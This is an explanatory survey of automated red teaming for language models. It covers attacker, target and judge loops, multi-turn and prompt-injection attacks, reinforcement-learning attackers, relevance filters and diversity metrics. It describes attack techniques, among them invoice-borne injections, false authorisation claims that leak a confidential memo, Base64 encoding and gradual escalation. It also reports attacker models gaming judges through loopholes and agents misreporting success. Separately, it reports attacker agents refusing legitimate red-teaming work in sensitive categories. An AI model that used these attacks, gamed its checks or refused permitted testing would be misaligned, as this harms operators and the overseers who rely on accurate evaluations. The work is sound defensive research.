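# Automated Red Teaming: Generating Relevant and Varied Attacks over Many Turns

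## What automated red teaming does and where it falls short

Automated red teaming tests an AI system by having a second AI model, or a search program, write the test inputs. Developers use it to find inputs that make the system misbehave before a user or an adversary does. Most of the research concerns large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models used in chatbots and in agents, which also take actions such as searching the web or sending email.

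The term "red team" comes from American military exercises, in which a "blue team" fought a "red team" that played the enemy. Computer security adopted the term for exercises in which skilled attackers try to get into a network, and AI developers then borrowed it and used it more loosely. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, the field has no established best practices and no agreed definition of "breaking" a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) emphasizes coverage, the share of a system's possible failures that the testing reaches.

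In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by companies, and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to hold the model back. Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", though they don't call the practice useless. Automation adds another source of confusion. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that once machines both write and score the attacks, red teaming starts to look like ordinary safety benchmarking, which runs a fixed set of test questions.

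### The attacker, the target and the judge

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) divide automated red teaming into three stages. An attacker model generates test inputs, the target model replies to each, and a judge (in their case a trained classifier) marks the replies that count as failures. They tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters for offensive language. An attacker with no special training wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply.

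As a harmless example of one pass through the loop, suppose a railway company has instructed its chatbot to talk only about trains. The attack goal, meaning the specific failure the attack tries to produce, is for the chatbot to urge the customer to exercise daily. This goal comes from *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), in which an LLM generated hundreds of such goals, each with a matching criterion for the judge. The paper tested prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that the user never gave. Any unwanted behaviour counts as a failure in that test, so the goal doesn't have to be dangerous.

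The attacker receives the goal and writes a message, *p*. The target *M* produces a reply, *y* = *M*(*p*). The judge, here another LLM, reads the reply and answers yes or no to whether it urges daily exercise. The score is the probability the judge gives to "yes". If the chatbot has only listed the morning trains, the score is close to zero, and the attacker tries something else. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful across many passes.

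The target is the model together with its configuration, such as the operator's instructions and the setting that controls how random its replies are, so the same model with a different company's instructions is a different target. The judge can be, for example, a person, a moderation model, or a few lines of code that look for a social security number. A test can be judged accurately and still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining misbehaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus", which a program could check without error.

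### One prompt, many attempts, or a conversation

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field written at the bank Capital One, sorts attacks by their number of turns. A turn is one message from the attacker and the target's reply.

A single-turn attack is one prompt, sent once. It takes few resources to run in bulk, and it suits applications that keep no memory of earlier messages. The standard public test sets also contain single-turn attacks, and *AMT-X* (2026) criticises those sets for understating the risk from adversaries who adapt over a conversation.

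An iterative attack starts from one prompt and revises it over repeated attempts. The attacker keeps a record of its attempts and the judge's scores, but the target has no memory of earlier versions. In the railway case, this would mean twenty differently worded requests in twenty separate chats. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an account of OpenAI's automated attacker, compared independent attempts with attempts that each built on the last. For the same number of queries to the target, building on earlier attempts succeeded more often, and the advantage grew as the number of queries rose.

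A true multi-turn attack takes place inside one conversation and uses the target's own earlier replies. The attacker might ask the railway chatbot how far the hotel is from the station, then whether the walk is pleasant, then whether a visitor would do well to walk it every morning. No message looks like an attack when read alone. Perez and colleagues write the attacker's *i*-th message as a draw from

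*p*(*xᵢ* | *yᵢ₋₁*, *xᵢ₋₁*, …, *y₁*, *x₁*),

where the *x*'s are the attacker's messages and the *y*'s the target's replies. The single prompt is the special case in which nothing stands to the right of the bar.

Papers use these labels inconsistently. Purpura and colleagues classify iterative attacks as multi-turn, though they note that such attacks do not rely on a rich conversation history, while *AMT-X* lists the two separately. Readers therefore need to check whether a "multi-turn" success rate refers to one long conversation or a series of separate attempts. Some systems also use the types in sequence. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test that sends each prompt once and opens a conversation only if that single prompt fails. A panel of judges then gives the attacker feedback after every turn.

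### How an attacker learns

The simplest attacker is an off-the-shelf LLM instructed to write attacks. A stronger one is trained with reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a goal, it assigns a probability to every message it might write. Training consists of sampling messages from the policy, giving each a numerical score called the *reward*, and adjusting the policy so that high-scoring messages become more probable. The reward here is mostly the judge's verdict.

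One widely used recipe, group relative policy optimisation, makes the adjustment by comparing messages written for the same goal. Each message gets an advantage,

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *r* is its reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group. If two messages out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The two successful messages become more likely next time and the other six less likely. Nothing in this arithmetic separates a new trick from the hundredth repetition of an old one. The usual result is mode collapse, the narrowing of the attacker's output to a few kinds of attack: in the most successful of Perez and colleagues' trained attackers, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

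To detect repetition automatically, a tester needs a number for how alike two texts are. Researchers commonly get it from an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Treating two lists as arrows **a** and **b**, cosine similarity is

cos *θ* = **a**·**b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus that. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports the average similarity over all pairs of attacks written for the same goal. By that measure reinforcement learning did not automatically increase variety, and successful attacks from the untrained model were on average slightly more varied than those from the best trained ones. The measure compares texts, though, and two attacks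 can share a strategy while sharing hardly a word.

### What the attacks are for

Developers use the attacks for evaluation and adversarial training. Evaluation, usually done before release, measures how often the target fails and at what. Adversarial training uses the successful attacks to teach the target to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *PIPETTE* that researchers interested only in evaluation discard whatever the attacker wrote during its own training and run the finished attacker on new tasks, whereas a developer who wants training data keeps every successful attack the attacker writes during training. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues used their attacker for both purposes, generating training prompts for GPT-5.6 and measuring the model's progress.

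Repetition weakens an evaluation because the result covers fewer kinds of attack. Perez and colleagues write that finding no failures is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested. A hundred rewordings of one trick make a very narrow distribution. A high attack success rate on them reflects one weakness counted a hundred times, and a low rate shows only that the target withstands that trick. The problem also occurs outside trained attackers. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that many prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, differed only superficially.

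Repetition also affects what a clean result can prove. CSET gives the usual answer, that red teaming can show a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, replaces that rule with a threshold, a failure rate that can be calculated. A clean result on a test of modest size is strong evidence against failures more common than that rate, stronger even than a single reproduced failure would be in the other direction. For rarer failures, no fixed test of feasible size gives the required evidence of safety. The calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent, which rewordings of the same trick are not.

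Training a model on repetitive attacks leaves it more vulnerable to attacks it has not seen. He and colleagues ran two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith broke the model on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke it on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. In its worst result of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection still failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

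He and colleagues think PISmith's extra successes probably came from applying the same few strategies to more tasks. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look. The final test had only 40 tasks, so the gap is 19 failures against 11. In their three other comparisons, which varied the model and the training method, the gap was one or two tasks, and in one of them PISmith's data did better. The two attackers also differ in ways other than variety. Still, the experiment shows that a higher success rate does not guarantee better training data.

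Automated attacks can also be irrelevant. An attack is relevant if it tests the stated goal, on the system in question, under conditions that a real user or adversary could create. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the target was told never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check flagged the Chinese characters as a violation. In an evaluation, this records a failure that no operator would care about. As training data, it would do more harm, because it would push the target towards refusing to write Chinese. Attackers readily find such loopholes, since a loophole earns the same reward as a real weakness. They also break the rules of the test where they can, for instance by altering parts of a web page or tool that no outsider could reach, so Wallace and colleagues give invalid attacks a reward of zero.

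An attack can also follow every rule and still miss the target model's actual vulnerabilities. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) argues that earlier automated methods often led the attacker away from those vulnerabilities by scoring attacks against generic criteria. Evaluations that use such attacks miss failures, and training the target on them prepares it for the wrong attacks.

### The problems left open in 2025

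When Purpura and colleagues closed their survey in March 2025, they asked for research on adapting automated attackers so that they produce sets of attacks "both diverse and relevant to a given target system". The two demands pull against each other. Variety is easy to get by letting the attacker wander off the goal, and relevance by letting it repeat the one attack that works. They suggested several places to look, among them fine-tuning the attacker, giving it a separate model to plan strategy, and better search algorithms, and left room for "something entirely new". (Their survey also lists "relevance" among its metrics, but there the word refers to whether the target's reply addresses the prompt, which is a separate matter.)

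They also asked for automated multi-turn testing, where they judged that humans vastly outperformed machines. They based this judgment on *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), which compared human attackers who had many turns with automated attacks that had only one. The gap therefore reflects the number of turns as well as the attacker's skill.

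OpenAI's automated attacker has since found more working attacks than human red-teamers had on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, though Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack it would not try. They trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent commercial models, but they list multi-turn attacks among the areas in which it has had less training.

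## Deciding which attacks are relevant and keeping the attacker on target

The relevance of an attack covers four separate properties. Goal fit means that the attack serves the stated goal. System fit means that it suits the particular data and tools of the system under test. Access means that it uses only the access a real adversary would have, which is the main limit that validity rules enforce. Plausibility means that it resembles something a real user would write. An attack can have three of these properties and lack the fourth, and most remedies for irrelevant attacks address only one or two.

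### From a bank's policy to a set of tests

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) is a benchmark that measures whether automated red-teaming services can find security violations in ten open-source agent applications, across 46 scenarios. The attacker chooses its own wording, but each scenario fixes in advance the application, its starting state, a security policy, an attack goal that breaks the policy, limits on what the attacker may touch, and an "oracle", a program that inspects the evidence afterwards to determine whether the violation took place.

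One of the ten applications is a banking assistant that answers questions about accounts and makes payments. Suppose a bank runs a similar customer-service assistant under three rules: it discusses an account only with the holder, it pays only what the customer has asked it to pay, and it refers investment questions to a human adviser. The tester turns each rule into a goal by naming an event that would break it. The test plan must also cover who is writing, because the same breach can start with a fraudster or with a worried relative. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) criticises current automated methods for often fixing the risk categories and attack styles while ignoring who is writing. To include the user, the tester pairs each goal with a few user situations, forming a grid.

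| Attack goal | A customer or relative who means no harm | A fraudster with an account at the bank | A supplier whose invoice the assistant reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant discloses account details to someone other than the holder | A daughter asks for her father's balance while he is in hospital | The fraudster claims to be joint holder of a stranger's account | Text in the invoice tries to get the payer's balance sent to the supplier |
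| The assistant makes a payment the customer did not request | A customer asks whether a bill is due, and the assistant pays it | The fraudster tries to move money out of someone else's account | The invoice tries to redirect the payment to an account the customer never agreed to pay |
| The assistant gives investment advice | A customer asks where to put an inheritance | (no test: the fraudster gains little) | The invoice advertises a fund, and the assistant recommends it |

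The top row illustrates goal fit. The fraudster tests the goal by claiming to be a joint account holder. A conversation that ends with the assistant explaining how banks keep balances confidential doesn't test it, however helpful the assistant was, because no one's details were disclosed.

System fit depends on what this assistant can read and do. An attack through an invoice fits, because the assistant reads invoices and can pay them. An attempt to make it delete files from a server does not fit if it has no tool to do so, because the bank would learn nothing useful even if the assistant agreed.

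What an attack can access depends on who the adversary is. A supplier writes its own invoices, so a test may put an instruction in one. The supplier cannot edit the bank's transaction records or the assistant's instructions, so an attack that relies on editing them is invalid. Zhou and colleagues enforce such limits by giving the attacker an interface that offers only the permitted operations. Set-up and checking use separate administrative access.

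A customer locked out while abroad might plausibly send a hurried, misspelt message asking for a transfer without the usual check. No worried customer would bury that request in ten pages of science fiction, but a fraudster might, so the relevance of the science fiction version depends on the column of the grid.

### Generating goals from risk categories

A bank can fill in nine cells by hand, but the developer of a general-purpose model has thousands to fill. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to draw up much of the grid. They started from eight broad risk categories, such as privacy and misinformation, and divided each into axes, buckets and descriptors. For bias, they adopted an existing scheme, in which "Ability" is an axis and "Gen-Z" is a descriptor, and GPT-4 extended the pattern to the other seven categories.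 The result has 71 axes, 274 buckets and 2,255 descriptors.

They then combined each risk with each of six styles of questioning: direct, implied, set in a realistic situation, framed as role play, built on a false premise, and posed as a moral dilemma. The program that writes the questions tracks which descriptors it has covered and samples the less-covered ones more often, so the questions are spread evenly. It produced about 128,000 questions, roughly 57 per descriptor.

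Spreading questions evenly across risks lets us compare models on each risk. Zhang and colleagues put 24,250 of the questions to six open models. Zephyr-7B and Vicuna-7B had similar overall safety scores, 76 and 78 out of 100, but Zephyr scored higher on misinformation (84 to 75) and lower on crime (66 to 82). However, an even spread gives rare or minor risks as many questions as common or severe ones. Every target also receives the same opening questions, most of which would be of little use for testing the bank's assistant.

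*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes each category before writing tests for it. One module breaks a category such as hate speech into components, such as coded language, and identifies where each might occur, from social media to academic writing. A second module then writes the tests. Each test describes the harmful scenario and the outcome to expect if the target fails, so each has its own criterion for success, much as each goal does in the work of Beutel and colleagues.

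The system reached an attack success rate of 90% against Llama-3-8B across all 314 of the narrowest categories in AIR, a taxonomy of AI risks. A fixed set of human-curated tests covering the same categories reached 21%. That comparison favours the automated system, which rewrites its tests in response to the target and replaces those that keep failing with new ones modelled on the successes. Relevant tests that the target handles well therefore tend to drop out, so the 90% reflects the target's weak spots within each category more than its performance across the whole category.

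### Generating goals from the system itself

In *RedAgent*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fit the attack to the target. Their attacker asks the target what it is and what it can do until it has a profile, then writes a goal to match, such as malicious code for a coding assistant or a violent script for an assistant that writes video scripts. They report finding 60 severe vulnerabilities in tests on 60 popular custom versions of ChatGPT, with no more than two queries for each vulnerability.

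When Xu and colleagues tested general-purpose models, the attacker worked from a fixed list of 50 goals and needed just under five queries on average. They conclude that applications with added data or tools are easier to break than the models underneath. But some of the gap may come from the goals, because the attacker picked its own for the applications and could pick ones that suited it.

A target's description of itself can also leave things out. The bank's assistant might describe itself as a helper for account questions and never mention that it reads invoices. *X-AgentRed* (2026) avoids this by working from the descriptions of the system's tools. The attacker notes each tool's effects, the harm it could do and what has to happen before it can run, then links the tools into a graph, which had 914 tools and 29,367 connections. To build a scenario, it picks a harm, starts at a tool that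 could cause it and walks backwards through the graph at random. At the bank, such a walk might lead from the payment tool to the invoice reader, and from there to the supplier. The attacker balances its sampling across harms, and a task that the target merely fails to finish doesn't count as a successful attack.

People can also state the goals themselves, in ordinary language. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that takes these goals from an operator, then chooses and runs the attacks. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one operator at the security firm Dreadnode used it to run 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours. The article argues that people's work then shifts to reviewing the results and deciding which of several hundred findings matter for a particular deployment and which are only scoring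 errors.

### Why attackers miss the goal

A trained attacker optimizes for the judge's score, which is only a proxy for the goal. An agent can claim to have sent confidential data when it has sent nothing, or send the data without saying so. Zhou and colleagues therefore record a red-teaming service's claims of success separately and rely on the oracle's evidence. In their banking application, the harness plants the attacker's material before it records the baseline transactions, so records the attacker created cannot be mistaken for the assistant's actions.

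An agent can cooperate with an attacker without committing a violation. In one of their trials, Promptfoo, a commonly used red-teaming tool, sent a coding agent ten messages to try to get a secret key. The agent helped in part by running a login test with the key and reporting the outcome, but none of its ten replies contained the key, and the oracle recorded no violation. A judge that rewarded cooperation would have trained the attacker to ask for login tests instead of extracting the key.

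Ambiguous rules give the attacker another way to score without finding a real weakness. The Chinese reply that broke a ban on symbols was one example, and Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used such edge cases. In another, the target had to name the first car brand in the incoming message. The attacker labelled part of its text as a database record and the rest as the message, and the target named the first brand in the second part. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether "message" means the whole text or only the part labelled as the message. In one training run the attacker specialised in attacks of this sort, and OpenAI made them into a separate benchmark. A bank that finds such a case may do better to rewrite the rule than to retrain the model.

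The attacker's goal can also drift as it revises its prompts. A target that refuses one request will often answer a milder one, so an attacker trying to get a better response has a reason to soften its prompt. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an attacker whose goal is to find out how to cut down a stop sign. A prompt asking how a criminal would do it is still on topic, but one asking how to repair a fallen stop sign is not, even though the two look much alike.

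An attacker can stop attacking during a long conversation. In preliminary 30-turn runs for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), the attacker began to drop its objective and copy the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns, and by the end it was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to the attacker having been trained only on single messages, while a long conversation fills up with the target's courteous prose. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley lowered the limit to 10 turns and explicitly instructed the attacker not to mirror the target.

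### When the attacker refuses to attack

Most capable models have had safety training, which can stop them from writing attacks. GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary tests. When the attacker refuses, it uses up a turn without attacking the target, and evaluators who don't check for this will count the turn as an attack the target resisted.

Fine-tuning makes the attacker refuse less often, but it doesn't eliminate refusals. Owiredu-Ashley trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 10,724 examples of attacks, and it still refused three times, always in conversations with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment had only 15 conversations in total, too few to rank Gemini. But the refusals show why a report should separate turns in which the target resisted an attack from turns in which the attacker sent none. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction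 by recording execution failures separately from completed runs.

Refusals also affect some goals more than others. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the Dreadnode paper, told Help Net Security that the agent running the tests sometimes declines legitimate work because its underlying model interprets the operator's objective as harmful. This happens in sensitive categories, such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an evaluation can be least thorough where a missed failure would do the most damage.

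Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge. The attacker in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) is first fine-tuned, partly to relax its safety constraints. For some experiments, OpenAI used an internal "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Each of these approaches gives the tester a model that will write attacks on request, and that model needs guarding too. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts but lists the fine-tuned attacker among the released materials.

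### Pruning attacks that leave the topic

The best-known remedy for drift is the filter in Mehrotra and colleagues' Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). TAP uses an attacker model, the target, and an evaluator model that checks whether prompts are on topic and also serves as judge. For an original request *Q* and a candidate prompt *P*, Off-Topic(*P*, *Q*) is false if *P* asks for the same information as *Q*, and true otherwise.

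In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every prompt it has kept. The evaluator deletes the off-topic ones, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. The search ends when an answer scores 10 or after ten rounds. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

Suppose ten prompts have produced 40 variations, of which 15 have drifted. The filter removes those 15, the target receives the other 25, and the best ten survive. Without the filter, the target receives all 40, and the drifted prompts compete for the same ten places. A prompt that the target refuses scores very low, so a harmless question that gets a helpful answer may displace it by scoring only slightly higher. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that once more than ten candidates have drifted, the drifted prompts can displace every on-topic one. The search then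 continues from prompts that are no longer aimed at what the tester wanted.

"Tree of Attacks: Jailbreaking Black-Box LLMs Automatically" tests the effect of pruning on 50 harmful requests put to GPT-4 Turbo. With pruning, TAP succeeded on 84% of the requests and sent the target an average of 22.5 queries per request. Without pruning, it succeeded on 72% and sent 55.4. The difference in success is only six requests, so the saving in queries is the firmer result.

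Those figures include only the messages sent to the target. They leave out the evaluator call that the filter needs for every candidate, and the attacker's calls to write candidates that the filter discards. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou and colleagues counted all model calls and found that TAP used 762 per test case against Llama-3.1-70B. PAIR, a simpler method that revises a prompt without branching or pruning, used 26 and had the same 60% success rate. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR, by 66% to 53%, but again used many times more calls. Many of those extra calls presumably come from branching. Pruning helps most when queries to the target are scarce, for example when the target is a live service that limits or monitors its users.

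The filter has lasted. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on TAP and describes the same yes-or-no check before each query.

Other systems allow more latitude. The relevance checker in *AutoRedTeamer* compares each rewritten test with the whole scope of the risk category, so a test is replaced only if it strays well outside the category. When an attack starts to deviate, the planner in *RedAgent* uses an action called "align the goal", which Xu and colleagues say lets it write a new plan or modify the goal. Modifying the goal ends the deviation by changing the goal to fit the attack, so a tester who permits this should check that the successes still answer the original question.

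### Rules on access and OpenAI's two filters

A topic filter doesn't restrict what the attacker can access. For prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues build most of these restrictions into the test itself. The attacker may change one tool response, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a small set of unprivileged files, and the harness inserts the change at a position fixed in advance. The attacker may not change files that contain the user's standing instructions. Programmatic and LLM checks may also require the attack to match the format of the tool's normal output or stay under a certain length. A replacement image must preserve the facts that the user's task depends on, because otherwise the attacker could make the target fail just by removing the answer.

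Giving invalid attacks zero reward changes the earlier example of group relative policy optimisation, in which two messages out of eight succeeded, each with an advantage of about +1.7. If one of the two turns out to have altered a file that no outsider could reach, its reward drops to zero, the group's mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.33. The invalid message now has an advantage of about −0.4, and the legitimate success rises to about +2.6. Training then steers the attacker away from the loophole and reinforces the legitimate attack more strongly than before.

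A valid attack that a check rejects by mistake also gets −0.4, so over many rounds the attacker learns to avoid whatever the check rejects. An attack that breaks the rules earns zero, the same as a valid attack that fails, so the attacker is penalized no more for breaking the rules than for failing. Wallace and colleagues judged their checks highly effective based on qualitative inspection, which gives little idea of how many valid attacks the checks reject.

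For jailbreaks, in which the attacker tries to get content that the model's policy forbids, the reward measures how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. Wallace and colleagues added two filters to stop the attacker from gaming that measure. One keeps attacks on goal by rejecting those that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, since the reply would score as harmful without telling the user anything materially new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation.

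### What strict filters throw away

The filter against supplied content suits goals that concern dangerous knowledge, where the harm lies in the information, but it suits fraud less well. If a fraudster pastes a clumsy scam letter into the bank's chat and asks for it to be rewritten in the bank's style, the reply contains no new facts but makes the letter more convincing. The bank would want to know that its assistant had helped. A translation can also do harm if the person asking could not read the original.

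The plausibility filter can hide whole classes of attack. GCG, a search method that uses the target's internal weights, produces strings of characters that no customer would type. Mehrotra and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 54% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, while TAP, which produces readable prompts, succeeded on 4%. A tester who excluded unreadable text would have rated that model nearly safe.

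Which attacks are relevant also depends on the attacker's access to the model. An outsider doesn't have the weights of a closed commercial model, so they would have to find the strings on an open model and hope they also work on the closed one. Of 50 GCG strings that worked on the open model Vicuna, none broke GPT-4, four broke GPT-3.5 and eight broke Google's PaLM 2. A bank that uses a closed model would therefore miss fewer working attacks by leaving out such strings, though it could still miss some. Encoded requests need no special access. In Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout, attacks in Base64, a scheme that turns text into unreadable characters, succeeded 75% of the time, Help Net Security reports.

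A topic filter that examines one message at a time would also delete the harmless opening of a gradual attack. In *REDCODER*, Mo, Liu and colleagues test coding assistants for weaknesses from a standard industry list. Their attacker begins with ordinary questions about good programming practice and turns towards insecure code only later, so the filter would label its early messages Off-Topic. Their evaluator examines the code after the conversation ends, which lets the attacker start indirectly as long as it eventually gets vulnerable code. The attacker obtained such code in 61% of its conversations with CodeGemma-7B and 65% of those with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

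Limits on access can also be too tight. In a second trial by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker was an ordinary member of a company chat group. A private agent held a confidential memo on a merger, and the attacker could not contact it, but the group's shared assistant could. The assistant refused at first, then accepted a false claim of authorisation, fetched the memo's three protected details and posted them to the group, all within five messages. The scenario restricted where the attacker could write, but not what the attack could reach from there. If the testers had ruled the private agent out of scope because the attacker could not contact it directly, they would have missed the leak.

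Filter errors of this kind don't show up in the attack success rate, because a rejected attack never reaches the target. A tester can look for them by keeping the rejected attacks, running a random sample against the target and having a person read the results. An attack in the sample was wrongly rejected if it causes a failure the operator would want fixed.

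## Measuring how varied a set of attacks is

The attacks in a set can all be relevant and still be near copies of one another. If 100 attacks on the bank's assistant succeed, they may differ in goal (disclosing a balance, redirecting a payment), in strategy (a false claim of authority, an invented emergency) or only in wording. Any of these differences can raise a "diversity score", so readers need to know which kind it measures.

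In evaluation, variety of goals matters most, because each goal represents a failure the operator wants to know about. The tester normally sets the goals, so measuring their variety takes little more than counting them and reporting a success rate for each. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* warns that without this breakdown, an attacker trained against a broad content-safety judge might elicit only profanity without anyone noticing. Within each goal, variety of strategy matters because models have different weaknesses. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled the strategies in successful attacks on several commercial models. Fictional framing was the most common strategy against GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions were the most common against Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker limited to either strategy would probably have made one of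 the two models look safer than it is.

For training, variety of strategy matters most, since the target learns only from the failures it encounters. *Auto-RT* (2025) measures this variety by defending the target against the first round of strategies, attacking again, and recording how often the new attacks succeed. An attacker with only one strategy should do badly in the second round. Variety of wording matters less, and mainly keeps the target from learning to refuse a stock phrase while still granting the same request when it is worded differently.

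### Overlap in wording

The simplest measures count shared *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* words. BLEU, a score first developed for machine translation, compares a text with one or more reference texts:

BLEU = *B* · (*P*₁ · *P*₂ · … · *P*ₙ)¹ᐟⁿ

Here *P*₁ is the share of the text's single words that also occur in the references, *P*₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. *B* lowers the score of texts shorter than the references. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set against the others and averages the results. Researchers usually report 1 − self-BLEU, so that a higher score means a more varied set. *PersonaTeaming* uses this as its main measure, counting only single words.

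The announcements "the train leaves at noon" and "the train leaves at nine" share four of five words and three of four two-word runs, so BLEU up to two words is √(0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 0.77, and the diversity is 0.23. The first announcement and "at midday the service departs" share no two-word runs, so BLEU is zero and the diversity is 1, the maximum, although both announce the same train.

A related measure, distinct-*n*, divides the number of different *n*-grams in a set by the total number, and has the same weakness. *VERA-V* (2025), which attacks models that read images as well as text, reports a self-BLEU of about 0.44 as confirmation that its attacker covers several modes, but one strategy in many wordings could produce the same score.

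### Distance between embeddings

Embeddings deal better with paraphrase. For *m* attacks, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

*D* = [2 / (*m*(*m* − 1))] · Σ (1 − cos *θᵢⱼ*),

where the sum runs over every pair of attacks and cos *θᵢⱼ* is the similarity of attacks *i* and *j*.

If the attacks in a set have different goals, *D* mostly measures how much their topics differ. Song and colleagues paired 50 harmful goals with strategies from two published catalogues, had a language model write the attacks, and embedded the attacks with two models. Attacks with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of about 0.7. Changing the strategy lowered this average by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the goal lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37.

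The tester can avoid this by comparing only attacks on the same goal. Song and colleagues also adjust the embeddings until no linear predictor can recover the goal from them, though a nonlinear predictor might still do so. ADV-LLM, an earlier attacker, scored 0.30 across the goals of AdvBench before the adjustment and 0.004 after it, so nearly all its apparent variety had come from the list of goals it was given.

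Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compares within goals to find out how much variety an attacker loses in training. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is

ADR = Σ *D*(*g*, trained) / Σ *D*(*g*, untrained),

where *D*(*g*, ·) is the mean pairwise distance among the valid attacks on goal *g* and both sums run over the same goals. A value of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread. Tava sets the mark for a reduction at 0.75, and all three attackers in the experiment finished below it.

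Suppose the untrained attacker's distances on three goals are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the trained attacker's are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.12. ADR is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the threshold, but the average of the three separate ratios is 0.82, which is above it. ADR gives more weight to goals where the attacker started out varied, so the ratio for each goal is worth publishing too. ADR also doesn't measure how varied the attacks were before training, so an attacker that uses the same single trick before and after training has an ADR close to 1.

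### Counting strategies

A more direct approach is to label each successful attack with its strategy and look at the shares. If *p*ₖ is the share of strategy *k*, the concentration is

*C* = Σ *p*ₖ²,

and 1/*C* is the effective number of strategies, meaning the number of equally common strategies that would give the same concentration. If 100 successes split 90/5/5 over three strategies, *C* = 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815, and the effective number is about 1.2. An even split over four strategies gives *C* = 0.25 and an effective number of 4.

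Another effective number, *e*ᴴ, uses the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ and gives rare strategies more weight. The even split still gives 4, but the 90/5/5 split gives 1.5. The two formulas can differ more in real data. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) grouped 73 websites by design type and got 6.0 effective types from concentration and 8.0 from entropy. A report of "effective strategies" therefore has to include the formula used. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used entropy and reported 4.6 effective strategies for an attacker trained by self-play, against 1.9 for one trained alone.

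The count also depends on how finely the labels divide the attacks. Song and colleagues used a list of seven strategies in training and one of 397 in evaluation. If one list has a single entry for fiction and another separates stories, screenplays and thought experiments, the same attacks will get different counts.

### The Vendi score, and two measures that disagree

The Vendi score gives an effective number without labels. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table *K* that holds the similarity of every pair of items, with 1 for an item compared with itself. They divide the table by the number of items, *n*, and find its eigenvalues *λᵢ*, which are non-negative and sum to 1 for any suitable similarity function. The score is

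*VS* = exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*).

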